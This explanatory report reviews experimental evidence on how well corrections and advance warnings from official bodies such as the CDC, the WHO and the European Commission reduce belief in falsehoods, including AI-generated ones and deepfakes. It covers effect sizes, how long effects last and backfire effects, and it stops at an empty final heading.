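# Do official channels blunt persuasion by AI-generated falsehoods?

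## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Governments and public agencies answer false claims by publishing accurate information, such as a health ministry's page on vaccine safety or an election office's notice that the polls are still open. This practice is far older than generative AI, which makes text, images, audio and video on request. But false material now costs almost nothing to make, and a chatbot (a program that converses in text) can argue for a false claim and answer objections to it. Researchers have partly measured how much official information still weakens such claims.

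AI-made videos of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, drew millions of views, according to PBS's *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media*. One purported to show Kingston's airport in ruins. The education minister, Dana Morris Dixon, had seen many fakes arrive in WhatsApp groups and urged Jamaicans to "please listen to the official channels". Some people presumably did, and dropped the false belief. Others will have missed the appeal, or heard it and gone on picturing a wrecked airport. An experiment can measure how many people fall into each group, within limits, but a news report cannot.

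### The basic terms

An official channel is a website, account, broadcast or leaflet through which a government body, or an intergovernmental one such as the World Health Organization (WHO), speaks to the public. An AI-generated falsehood is a false claim presented in AI-generated text, images, audio or video, or one that a chatbot argues for. These chatbots run on large language models, AI systems trained to predict and produce text.

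This is narrower than what researchers usually mean by misinformation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association (APA), defines misinformation as anything demonstrably false or otherwise misleading, whatever its source or motive. Its example is a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The story became the most shared on Facebook in the first quarter of 2021. There was no evidence that the vaccine caused the death, but every word of the headline was accurate, and an agency cannot rebut such a headline by calling it false.

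A correction, or debunking, is a message that tells people a claim they have already encountered is false, and usually why. An advance warning, or prebunking, prepares people for a misleading claim or technique before they meet it, and often refutes it. Both target misperceptions, which are beliefs that contradict the best available evidence. Researchers usually measure these beliefs on a rating scale.

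Source credibility is how expert and how trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. *Processing political misinformation* defines expertise as the ability to give accurate information and trustworthiness as the willingness to give it. The paper ranks trustworthiness above expertise for corrections, partly on the basis of unpublished data. If that ranking is right, the expertise that public agencies usually have helps their corrections less than being trusted would.

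### What an official message has to achieve

An official message must meet four conditions to blunt a falsehood. It must appear in time and reach the people who encountered the falsehood. They must accept it as authentic and honest, and it must outweigh the falsehood in their minds for long enough to matter. Each case examined later tests one or more of these conditions.

Timing matters because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen repeatedly, and the first few exposures add the most belief. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that corrections were weaker when time had passed since the falsehood, when people had seen it several times, or when it came from a credible source. Fact-checkers also check claims one at a time, while anyone with an AI model can produce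 hundreds of new ones.

Most experiments do not test reach, or whether a correction gets to its intended audience, because researchers show it to every participant who is supposed to see it. Van der Linden and colleagues note that outside the laboratory, fact-checks often miss their intended audience, partly because people inclined to believe the original claim avoid the rebuttal. Closed messaging groups like those the Jamaican minister described make this worse because an agency cannot see what circulates there. Most experimental results are therefore best read as evidence of what a correction does once people see it.

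Two separate doubts can keep people from accepting an official message. They may doubt that the agency issued it, which is reasonable when AI can forge a minister's voice as easily as anyone else's. Or they may believe the message is genuine but think the agency is lying. Baird, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *False and Misleading Information*, an evidence summary for the UK's Government Office for Science, concluded that corrections work best when they are prompt, include an explanation and come from trusted sources.

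What people learn from a correction fades, because they forget the correction or forget that its source was credible. Few studies follow people for long, but in one that van der Linden and colleagues cite, a correction still had part of its effect up to two years later. In the studies they review, the effects of advance warnings lasted at least a week, and three months or more when people got brief reminders.

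### How researchers measure an effect

The standard method is the randomised experiment. Researchers assign participants to groups by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in the message they receive. They then compare each group's outcome with that of a control group, which gets no message or an unrelated one.

In *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024) had 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland each read a misleading online article on climate change or COVID-19 vaccines. The control group read only the article. The others also got an advance warning or a correction, either unsigned or attributed to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Participants then said whether they would share the article approvingly. The unsigned correction lowered the proportion who would by 9.2 percentage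 points compared with the control group (a fall from 30% to 21% is nine percentage points). The Commission's correction lowered it by 7.1 points. The advance warning lowered it by 5.8 points when unsigned and by 4.4 when attributed to the Commission.

Naming the Commission made no significant difference to any outcome, except that among people with little trust in the EU, the signed correction lowered the article's credibility less than the unsigned one did. The team measured trust after the experiment, so the messages may have shifted it, and some of the team worked at the Commission's own research centre. Still, this is a reasonable first indication that an official signature neither makes a correction much more effective nor ruins it.

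Studies use different scales, and Cohen's d puts them on a common one. Suppose people rate a false claim from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Those who saw only the claim average 4.0, those who also saw a correction average 3.4, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far individual answers scatter around the average, is 1.5. Then d is the difference divided by the spread:

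d = (4.0 − 3.4) / 1.5 = 0.4

If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 66 of every 100 corrected people rate the claim lower than the average uncorrected person does. By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

A further group, which never saw the claim, averages 2.8. The falsehood therefore raised belief by 1.2 points, and the correction removed 0.6, leaving 0.6. The correction effect is d = 0.4, and so is the persistence of the falsehood, measured against people who never saw it. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín confused these two comparisons in a much-cited 2023 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies). They gave the persistence effects a minus sign and averaged them with the correction effects. After later fixes to the data, the result was d = 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the abstract reported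 that attempts to debunk science-related misinformation were on average unsuccessful.

The behavioural scientist Joe Simmons compared this to telling a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five that the diet did nothing. When Simmons (2025) separated the two kinds of result in *Meaningless Means #4*, he got 0.48 for correction and −0.39 for persistence. Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the pooling in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, partly because only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects, and partly because they take debunking to mean falsifying a belief, whereas others take it to mean reducing one. They put the correction effect alone at 0.39.

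That second figure is the relevant one for whether official channels *blunt* falsehoods, since a correction can weaken a falsehood's effect without eliminating it. The figure may somewhat overstate how well corrections work. Chan and Albarracín found signs that researchers leave ineffective corrections unpublished, and Simmons warns against relying on any average across studies this different.

The outcome a study measures matters as much as its method. A belief is what someone takes to be true (this vaccine causes autism), an attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view (vaccination is a bad idea), an intention is a plan (I will not take my child), and behaviour is what someone actually does. According to the APA statement, misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs, considerably smaller effects on attitudes, and, on average, small effects on intentions. In one randomised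 trial, five social media posts with false claims about COVID-19 vaccines slightly reduced the number of people in Britain and the United States who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated.

Few researchers have measured behaviour directly, and the best hints come from outside the laboratory. Using data from 166 countries, one team linked each extra point on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation to a vaccination rate two percentage points lower, though this correlation could have other causes. Another team found that media coverage of the false link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism reduced childhood immunisation in Italy.

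An official correction may change what people do much less than it changes what they believe. But the falsehood probably also affected their behavior less than their belief ratings suggest.

### Why a corrected claim keeps some of its force

Psychologists use the term continued influence effect for people's tendency to keep reasoning from a claim after someone has retracted it. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the classic test, a story about a warehouse fire. Participants read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and some later read that this was wrong. When asked what could have caused the explosions, many of the corrected readers still mention the liquids, though less than readers who saw no correction. They usually mention them more than readers who never heard about the liquids. According to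 *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*, the effect can persist even when people demonstrably remember the correction.

The size of misinformation's remaining influence after correction is less settled than its existence. Across 32 studies and 6,527 people, Walter and Tukachinsky found a barely statistically significant correlation of r = −.05, or roughly 0.1 in Cohen's d. Simmons's figure for science-related claims was nearly four times as large.

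There are two main explanations for why people keep relying on retracted claims, and both may be true. The first is that people build a mental picture of the event and prefer a false cause to the gap a retraction leaves. The second is that the claim and the retraction both stay in memory, but the claim comes to mind more easily. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested the first in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. Their 435 participants read about a waterworks shutdown, with an accusation and a retraction that came from either credible journalists or dubious bloggers. A credible accuser strengthened the claim's continued influence and a credible retractor weakened it, but only when readers learned who was speaking before they read the statement, not after. This favours the mental-picture explanation.

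An agency should probably put its name at the top of its message, where people see it first. It should probably also give the real cause, which helps to fill the gap in explanation that a bare denial leaves. Neither step fully removes a falsehood's influence. *Can you believe it?* (2021) reports that misinformation still influenced participants substantially after retractions they rated as highly credible.

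AI-made material can also still influence people who have been warned about it. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave 1,250 people in Britain a written account of a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake, a realistic AI-made video, of a witness accusing a local politician. Some first saw a notice that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was likely to be false. These viewers thought the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but guiltier than people who never saw the video did. Because the notice said only that the video was likely to be false, some of their remaining suspicion may have been reasonable. In three smaller experiments, though, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, told viewers outright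 that a confession video was a deepfake, and it still influenced them.

### Direct and borrowed evidence

A direct test would need an official speaker, an AI-generated falsehood and a control group in the same study. The hardest test would set an official correction against a chatbot that argues the other side. No known study does this, so the answer has to come from related studies.

Some of that work, such as the European experiment and the trials of corrections during the Zika and COVID-19 outbreaks, includes an official speaker but no AI. In other studies, the falsehood comes from AI but no official responds to it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot makes a false statement about health or nutrition, and the correction comes from a webpage, the same chatbot or a second "expert" chatbot. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and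 debunking* tested a correction against a misleading AI-written article. Surveys, and cases in which governments rebutted real rumours, are more realistic but usually lack a control group.

Joining these pieces requires assuming that a false claim behaves much the same whoever or whatever wrote it. Some evidence supports this for static text and images. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a research consortium based in Switzerland, pooled 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026), the panel found that giving people corrective information before exposure was the most consistent remedy against AI-made misinformation. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, two of the panel's researchers, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), put the effect at 0.17 to 0.43 standard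 deviations. These are the same units as Cohen's d, and the effect is in the same general range as that of corrections of human-written claims.

They add that most of the experiments used fixed passages of text, and that chatbots appear substantially more persuasive. The assumption is therefore weakest for conversation, where a chatbot can adapt the falsehood to each objection while the agency's web page stays the same.

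## Corrections signed by the CDC and the WHO

To learn what an agency's name adds to a correction, researchers have to keep the message the same and change only the sender. Emily Vraga and Leticia Bode, two American communication researchers, did this in 2016 with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They tested corrections of the rumour that genetically modified mosquitoes had caused the outbreak of Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects. The rumour could do practical harm because one proposal for containing Zika was to release modified mosquitoes to shrink the wild population.

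### A reply from the CDC

Vraga and Bode (2018), in *Using Expert Sources to Correct Health Misinformation in Social Media*, showed 1,384 college undergraduates a simulated Twitter feed. In most versions, a stranger shared a *USA Today* story that wrongly blamed the Zika outbreak on modified mosquitoes. A correction followed from another unknown user, the CDC, or both in either order. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, every correction contained the same information. A control group saw a feed that didn't mention Zika. Participants gave their views on the cause of the outbreak before and after seeing the feed.

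A correction from a single user did not measurably lower belief in the rumour, but one from the CDC did. Belief fell most when a user replied first and the CDC second. When the CDC replied first and a user second, the effect was slightly weaker than when the CDC replied alone. The control group had read neither the false story nor the CDC's reply, which made the comparison demanding, but belief still fell more among participants who had read both.

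Most of the change in belief came from people who had initially believed the rumour. Among those who had not, a user's reply posted after the CDC's caused some confusion, and Vraga suspects that the newspaper's name had made the story more credible to them.

Vraga and Bode found that the CDC lost no credibility by correcting the rumour, even among students who had been inclined to believe it. This may ease an agency's worry that arguing with strangers online looks undignified. But the American public generally respected the CDC in 2016, and trust in it has fallen since.

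### A WHO graphic that anyone can share

In May 2020, Vraga and Bode tested one of the WHO's "mythbuster" graphics, which the organisation made for people to share (*Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively*, 2021). The graphic corrected the claim that a hot bath prevents COVID-19, with the explanation that a bath does not raise body temperature.

The researchers recruited 1,596 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each one a mock Facebook feed. One group saw only unrelated posts. Another also saw a post recommending hot baths as protection against the virus. The other four groups saw the graphic, either as an ordinary post in a feed without the myth or as a reply to the hot-bath post. In each case, either the WHO or an unknown user shared it. The WHO's replies came from an "info bot" the researchers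 had invented.

Participants then rated two claims from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). The table shows the change, in points on that scale, in the belief that a hot bath raises body temperature, compared with the group that saw only unrelated posts. About a week later, 1,122 people answered again.

| Who shared the graphic, and where | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| The WHO, in a feed without the myth | −0.40 | −0.29 |
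| A user, in a feed without the myth | −0.26 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| The WHO, in reply to the myth | −0.46 | −0.35 |
| A user, in reply to the myth | −0.30 | −0.21 |

The second survey probably understates how long the effect lasted. At the end of the first survey, every participant, including the control group, saw the WHO graphic in an explanation of the study. The differences after a week therefore measure only the effect of one extra exposure to it.

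The graphic did much less to reduce belief that a hot bath prevents COVID-19, which is the claim that matters for health. That belief fell by only 0.05 to 0.14 points immediately afterward, and none of the changes was statistically significant. There was little belief to correct, because about 56% of the control group already thought the claim at least probably false and the hot-bath post persuaded hardly anyone. Belief in this claim was also almost unrelated to belief in the claim about body temperature in the control group (a correlation of 0.06), so disproving the body temperature claim gave people little reason to stop believing that baths prevent COVID-19. The body temperature claim is also partly true. Baths can raise body temperature by 0.5 to 1°C, which leaves it far below the roughly 56°C that inactivates the virus.

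Vraga and Bode expected the graphic to work better when the WHO shared it, but they found no significant difference between the WHO and the unknown user, or between posting before the myth and replying to it. Averaged over the two placements, the WHO's posts lowered the temperature belief by 0.43 points and the unknown user's by 0.28. A week later, the average reductions were 0.32 and about 0.15. Judging by the published standard errors, both gaps fall just short of significance, so a modest advantage for the WHO's account is still quite possible.

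The Twitter and Facebook results can both be right. On Twitter, the account name was the main sign of who was speaking, and a stranger's reply had no authority behind it. The Facebook graphic carried the WHO's name and an explanation, even when a stranger shared it. Vraga and Bode suspect this label is why it mattered so little who shared the graphic. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not test the graphic without the label.

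If it is correct, an agency does not need an account everywhere people talk, because its supporters can share a labelled graphic in closed messaging groups that officials cannot enter. But anyone with an image generator can just as easily put the WHO's name on a false graphic.

### Labels from thirteen sources

Jingwen Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested short fact-check labels on 1,198 American adults in August and September 2018, in *Effects of fact-checking social media vaccine misinformation on attitudes toward vaccines*. Each participant saw a mock Twitter page with a post claiming that a particular vaccine had done harm. One post claimed that the previous year's flu shot had caused 93,000 adverse reactions and 1,080 deaths. The control group saw only this page. Everyone else also saw a red warning sign, a sentence calling the post falsified, and the logo of the supposed fact-checker.

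The Communication Initiative's *Effects of Fact-Checking Social Media Vaccine Misinformation on Attitudes toward Vaccines* describes fact-checking labels from 13 sources of five kinds: health institutions such as the CDC, research universities, news media, fact-checking organisations and algorithms. Taken together, the labels made attitudes to vaccines more favourable by d = 0.21. The effect is small, but the labels gave no reasons, and attitudes usually change less than beliefs do.

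Participants rated health institutions and universities as more expert than the other sources. The researchers then estimated how much of each label's effect came through perceived expertise, and this part of the effect was larger for health institutions and universities. This is weaker evidence than a direct difference between groups, because the experiment assigned people to labels but could not assign their opinions about expertise.

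UC Davis' *Vaccine Myths on Social Media Can Be Effectively Reduced* reports that the labels worked about equally well on liberals and conservatives, and on people with more and less prior doubt about vaccines. They worked better on people prone to conspiracy theories, whom agencies usually expect to be hard to persuade.

*Infodemics and health misinformation*, a review of earlier reviews, also includes a pooled analysis in which the source of a health correction made a significant difference, with experts doing better. The Commission's signature added nothing in the European experiment, but the alternative there was an unsigned correction, whereas in the Zika study it was a correction from a stranger. An agency's name may help most when readers would otherwise have a reason to doubt the sender's knowledge.

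### When agency material failed

Two studies by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his collaborators gave less encouraging results. In *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?*, Nyhan and Reifler (2015) tested messages taken almost word for word from the CDC's website. In October 2012 they asked 1,000 American adults how much they worried about serious side effects from vaccines. They then randomly assigned participants to read why the flu vaccine cannot cause flu, to read about the dangers of flu, or to read nothing.

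Overall, 43% of respondents thought the vaccine could give people the flu. The correction lowered that share from 70% to 51% among the quarter who were very or extremely worried about side effects, and from 39% to 27% among everyone else. The proportion who said they were likely to get vaccinated dropped from 46% to 27% among the worried but did not change significantly among the rest. The text about the dangers of flu had no measurable effect in either group.

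Nyhan and Reifler infer that worried readers who had lost one objection thought of others to protect their attitude. The CDC's wording allows a simpler explanation. After denying that the nasal spray vaccine causes flu, the text listed reactions to it, including a runny nose, headache, chills and a sore throat. Readers already anxious about side effects might well have learned of more.

The evidence for the drop in intention comes from few people. The worried group had 226 members, about 75 in each of three conditions, and the confidence interval for the effect only just excludes zero. Haglin (2017) repeated the experiment in *The limitations of the backfire effect* and did not find the drop. It is therefore best treated as a reason to test messages on anxious readers before publishing them.

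The second study took place in Brazil, where Zika had caused an epidemic in 2015 and 2016. John Carey, Nyhan and three colleagues began with a face-to-face survey of 1,532 people. More than 63% wrongly believed that genetically modified mosquitoes spread the disease, according to Scientific American's *Attempts at Debunking "Fake News" about Epidemics Might Do More Harm*. In online experiments in 2017 and 2018, the team showed people rebuttals from the WHO's website saying there was no evidence that modified mosquitoes were responsible for the outbreak, or that vaccines or chemicals that kill mosquito larvae caused the birth defects.

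The rebuttals had no measurable effect on belief in the myths, but they weakened belief in six of nine accurate statements about Zika, which the rebuttals had not mentioned. In Science Friday's *When A Correction May Not Be Helpful* (2020), Nyhan attributes this to a "tainted truth" effect: people who learn that some of what they have heard is false become more sceptical of the rest, including the true parts. A correction that weakens true beliefs without reducing belief in the myth is worse for an agency than no correction.

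A CDC reply had reduced belief in the same mosquito rumour among American students, but the two experiments differed. Most of the students probably had little at stake in the rumour, while Brazil had just been through the epidemic and most of the Brazilians surveyed believed it. The students also saw the CDC's name on the reply, whereas neither the Brazilian text nor the flu text displayed its source prominently. Vraga, who was not involved in the Brazilian study, told Scientific American that she wondered whether clearer cues about the source would have changed more minds.

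A missing name is probably not the whole explanation. Corrective information worked better in the Brazilian team's third experiment, which covered yellow fever, a disease more familiar to Brazilians. But Dartmouth's *Lessons Learned From Addressing Myths About Zika and Yellow Fever Outbreaks* (2020) reports that neither the Zika nor the yellow fever material made people more willing to protect themselves or to support public measures against the diseases.

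### Does repeating a myth strengthen it?

Results like these added to a wider worry that corrections can strengthen the beliefs they are meant to correct, which researchers call a backfire effect. The two main proposed explanations are that people may hold a belief more firmly when a correction threatens something they identify with, and that repeating a myth to correct it may make it more familiar, until readers remember the claim and forget that it was false.

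The idea that corrections make people dig in comes largely from a 2010 experiment by Nyhan and Reifler. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found there. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) looked for the same reaction on 52 issues, with more than 10,100 participants, and did not find it on any of them.

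Even less evidence supports the idea about familiarity. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration came from an unpublished study of a flu-vaccine flyer that set myths beside facts. Half an hour after reading it, people misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts. *COVID-19 myth-busting* reports that such findings led to the advice that health communicators state the facts and leave out the myth.

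Some published research later supported the idea that repeating myths to correct them can backfire. In *Misinformation lingers in memory*, Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017) tested 120 people, some of whom read a list of vaccine myths and facts. A week later, those readers believed more strongly than the control group that vaccines cause autism. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) repeated the experiment with 380 people in Britain, using a list that paired ten myths with ten facts from WHO educational material. They added a group that saw the myths, marked as myths, without the facts. If repetition caused the backfire, this group should have shown it most strongly.

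No group believed the myths more than the control group did, either immediately or after a week. The paired list lowered concern about side effects and belief in the autism link immediately after reading, but the advantage had weakened a week later. Immediately after reading the list, 5% of people scored higher on vaccine concern than at the start, compared with 20% of the control group. Showing the myths alone did not backfire, but it did not clearly help either. None of the formats changed people's willingness to vaccinate.

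A Dutch trial among older people, *A media intervention applying debunking versus non-debunking content to combat vaccine misinformation*, compared a video that refuted myths with one that did not. Those who saw the refutation had 2.4 times the odds of rejecting the myth that vaccines cause autism. Agencies can evidently name a myth safely in most cases, as long as they also explain what is true.

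*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested whether correcting a claim people have never heard makes them believe it more. Two experiments found no such backfire. A third used scenarios chosen to make readers sceptical of the correction, and backfire appeared in their free-text answers but not on rating scales. The paper gives the example of a resident who distrusts local government, hears a city spokesperson make a self-serving denial, and believes the claim more as a result.

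The other exception comes from a real rumour, in Japan in 2020, that toilet paper was running out. *Impact of correcting misinformation on social disruption* combines Twitter and sales data from the episode. Far more people saw posts correcting the rumour than saw the rumour itself, and the number of people seeing corrections predicted sales. This is a correlation, and other causes are possible. But buyers may have believed there was no shortage and still gone to the shop early because they expected their neighbours to panic.

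### What a simulated feed leaves out

Like most correction experiments, these showed the correction to everyone assigned to see it, so they do not measure how many people it would reach outside an experiment. The people being corrected were also strangers to the participants, and Vraga acknowledges that people may react differently when they see a friend corrected.

The samples may also make the agencies' corrections look more effective than they are. The Zika participants were students. In the hot-bath study, 72% had a bachelor's degree or more and 63% were men, and the myth did not divide people by party. A correction of a politically charged claim could be much less effective among people who dislike the agency.

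Corrections are also hard to deliver. The WHO bot that answered individual Facebook posts was fictional, and a warning label under a post requires a platform willing to put it there. Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that social media companies have been scaling back their fact-checking. An agency can still reply from its own account, but it has to find the false post first.

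## How long COVID-19 corrections lasted and what they changed

The WHO's hot-bath graphic still had some effect a week after people saw it. But the same rumours kept returning throughout the pandemic, so an agency also needs to know whether a correction that people read in June still holds in August. Two of the researchers who had tested the Zika rebuttals in Brazil and five others measured this during the first year of COVID-19, using a panel, which surveys the same people several times.

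### Corrections that wore off

The American panel began with 4,438 people in May and June 2020, and the British panel with 5,456 people that September. In the first round, everyone rated a list of claims from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). The corrections targeted four false or unsupported claims: that the Chinese government created the virus as a bioweapon, that a group funded by Bill Gates patented it, that antibiotics prevent and treat COVID-19, and that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine is proven to do so.

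In the second round, a random half of the participants read four articles, adapted from the work of fact-checking organisations, that refuted these claims. The other half read four unrelated articles. The researchers randomised everyone again in the third round, so some people read the corrections twice, some once and some never. They also ran two single-round experiments in Canada, with 1,300 people in each.

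Belief in the four claims fell in every sample immediately after people read the corrections, by 0.23 points in the United States, 0.25 in Britain, and 0.17 and 0.14 in the two Canadian samples. The drops were small partly because belief was already low, at 7% to 32% of people depending on the claim and the country. The estimated relative reduction was about 30% in the United States, 45% in Britain and 16 to 19% in Canada.

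By the next round, about five weeks after the corrections in the United States and about eight weeks after in Britain, there was no detectable difference between people who had read them and people who had not. Any remaining effect was at most 0.055 points in the United States and 0.087 in Britain. At least three quarters of the American effect and about two thirds of the British one had therefore disappeared, though the British estimate pointed towards a small remaining effect.

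An agency can renew the effect of a correction by repeating it, but repetition did not make the effect last longer in this experiment. People who read the same articles in both rounds ended up no less misinformed than people who read them only in the third. When the Americans answered a fourth time, seven months later, neither reading still had a consistent effect. Two identical readings several weeks apart are a limited test of repetition, though, and a real campaign would use more messages and more messengers. The articles also named no source, so the experiment does not show whether an agency's name would have helped the corrections last.

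The researchers suggest that the effect of the corrections faded because there was so much other COVID-19 news. Political conflict over the pandemic is a less likely cause, because the effect faded similarly in Britain and the more divided United States.

### Who changed their minds

In the American panel, the corrections lowered belief more among people who approved of President Trump and, in the third round, among people with little trust in health institutions, the groups that agencies find hardest to reach. This is partly because these groups already believed more of the false claims. In relative terms, belief fell less among Trump's approvers, by 17% in the second round, against 32% among people who disapproved of him.

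The corrections also lowered belief in a claim they never mentioned, that the Chinese government was covering up the virus's escape from one of its laboratories. Most experts rejected that claim when the researchers designed the study, but the question was open again by the time they published. Reading that the virus was not a bioweapon lowered belief in the laboratory leak by 0.31 points among Americans in the second round and by 0.44 among the British. Both drops were larger than the average drop for the four claims the articles refuted.

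Readers seem to have taken a rebuttal of one accusation against the Chinese government as a rebuttal of a related one, and the articles did not state the limits of the evidence. An agency could easily make the same omission without noticing.

### Ten countries in the summer of 2021

Porter, Velez and Wood (2023), in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, ran a similar test on a much wider range of people. In June and July 2021 they surveyed 10,600 people in the United States, Brazil, Mexico, Peru, France, Germany, Nigeria, South Africa, India and Indonesia. Each person went through three trials, each about a different false claim. In each trial they saw nothing, the false claim alone, or the false claim followed by a correction from a fact-checking organisation. Two claims were the same in every country, that the Gates Foundation stood to make enormous profits from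 the vaccines and that mRNA vaccines alter people's DNA. The third was a claim popular in the participant's country.

Many people already believed the claims. Among those who saw neither the claim nor the correction, 51% believed the claim about the Gates Foundation and 36% believed the one about DNA.

Seeing a false claim made beliefs less accurate by 0.09 points on a four-point scale. Adding a correction made them more accurate by 0.16 points, so people who saw both had slightly more accurate beliefs than people who saw neither. The corrections worked least well on the third of participants who were most sceptical of vaccines. The false claims had no detectable effect on this group, presumably because they had already heard similar claims.

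The researchers surveyed participants in seven of the countries again two weeks later and found that about 39% of the small gain in accuracy remained. Everyone who had seen a false claim without a correction received one at the end of the first survey, so the only uncorrected people left for comparison were those who had seen neither. Compared with that group, the correction improved accuracy by 0.08 points at first and by 0.03 points after two weeks. The later effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). This is reasonably consistent with the American and British panels, in which the effect was no longer detectable after a longer gap.

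### Slowing the decay

*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two panel experiments with 6,983 people, in which the effects of corrections had largely disappeared within two weeks. The claims were about American politicians, for instance that Kamala Harris wanted to defund the police. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, the effect weakened after about five to seven days. Participants who then received short reminders to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate, without a repeat of the correction itself, held on to the corrected belief for up to two weeks.

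A brief reminder helped when a full second reading of the COVID-19 articles did not, most likely because of timing. The second reading came weeks later, when there was no effect left to reinforce, whereas the reminders were part of a study that tracked people over days. No one has compared the two schedules directly, but an agency with a limited budget would probably do better to follow up a correction within a week than to reissue it a month later.

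Advance warnings fade too, perhaps more slowly. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five experiments with 11,759 people. Text or video warnings could remain effective for a month, while game-based warnings seemed to wear off faster. Boosters designed to strengthen people's memory of the warning made its effect last longer.

### Did corrections change attitudes or vaccination?

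Porter and colleagues also asked people what they thought of vaccines and, if unvaccinated, how likely they were to get vaccinated. Neither the corrections nor the false claims detectably changed either answer. In the British and American trial described earlier, however, false posts slightly weakened people's intention to get vaccinated.

The null result for attitudes is more informative than the one for vaccination intentions. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change in attitudes as small as 0.055 standard deviations, so any effect it missed was probably tiny. For intentions, it had that chance only for effects of 0.27 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed an effect somewhat larger than what is conventionally called "small". The researchers also suggest that the false claims they tested may not have been what kept people from getting vaccinated. For example,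 someone who learns that mRNA doesn't alter DNA may still avoid the vaccine because they dislike needles or the government.

### Small shifts across two billion people

Few people go looking for corrections, and one way for a health body to reach the rest is to buy advertising.

Athey, Grabarz and colleagues (2023), in *Digital public health interventions at scale*, pooled 819 randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram advertising between December 2020 and November 2021. The ads came from 174 organisations, including health ministries, international non-profits and local groups, cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. They were meant to raise COVID-19 vaccination rates, so the results are evidence about public health messages in general more than about corrections.

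In each experiment, the platform randomly chose which users would see the advertisement. It then asked some users in both groups a survey question and counted the favourable answers. The table shows the average result for each question. "Not clear" means that the change could easily be due to chance.

| What the survey asked about | Favourable answers without the ad | Change with the ad, in percentage points |
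|---|---|---|
| Knowing where to get a vaccine | 57.5% | +1.23 |
| Whether people they respect approve of vaccination | 55.6% | +0.81 |
| Safety of the vaccine | 50.1% | +0.62 |
| Effectiveness of the vaccine | 50.5% | +0.45 (not clear) |
| Importance of vaccination | 67.2% | +0.43 |
| Whether the advertiser is a trustworthy source | 36.5% | +0.12 (not clear) |
| Willingness to get vaccinated | 51.7% | +0.10 (not clear) |
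| All questions together | 55.7% | +0.55 |

On average, the advertisements gained 0.55 percentage points, or about one changed answer for every 180 people. An effect of that size is hard to detect in a single campaign. Only 99 of the 819 experiments were significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would have produced about 82.

The shift still matters because the advertisements cost so little to show, about two cents per person. Athey and colleagues put the cost at $3.41 per changed answer, with roughly 180 people reached for each one. Across 2.1 billion people, a gain of 0.55 percentage points comes to about 11.6 million changed answers. For comparison, estimates for Ohio's vaccine lottery, which offered large cash prizes, range from $49 to $68 per additional vaccination. The same arithmetic applies to advertising a falsehood, and AI has made falsehoods cheaper to produce.

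Athey and colleagues had to estimate how many changed answers led to vaccinations, because privacy and legal rules kept advertisers from asking users whether they had been vaccinated. Across 2,710 American counties, they found that vaccination rates were about 0.6 percentage points higher where favourable answers were one point more common. Dividing the $3.41 cost per changed answer by 0.6 gives an estimated $5.68 for each additional vaccination.

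This calculation assumes that people whose answers improve because of an advertisement will go on to get vaccinated at the rate the county comparison implies. Athey and colleagues say they could not check this assumption. It would fail if the advertisement's effect were very short-lived, which the panel experiments give some reason to expect, or if something else prevented people from getting vaccinated. Counties with favourable opinions also differ from other counties in age, politics and access to health care, and any of these differences could raise vaccination rates regardless of opinion.

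Willingness to get vaccinated, the survey measure closest to actual behaviour, barely moved, but the result is inconclusive. Only 40 experiments asked about it, and the researchers calculated that it would have taken more than 4,000 to detect so small a change reliably.

Meta, which owns both platforms, had a stake in the results. One member of the team was a Meta employee and stockholder, another was a Meta contractor, and a third had received research funding from Meta and consulted for it. However, the data include nearly every experiment of this kind run on the two platforms in the period, so nobody could have selected only the favourable ones.

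### Counting vaccinations

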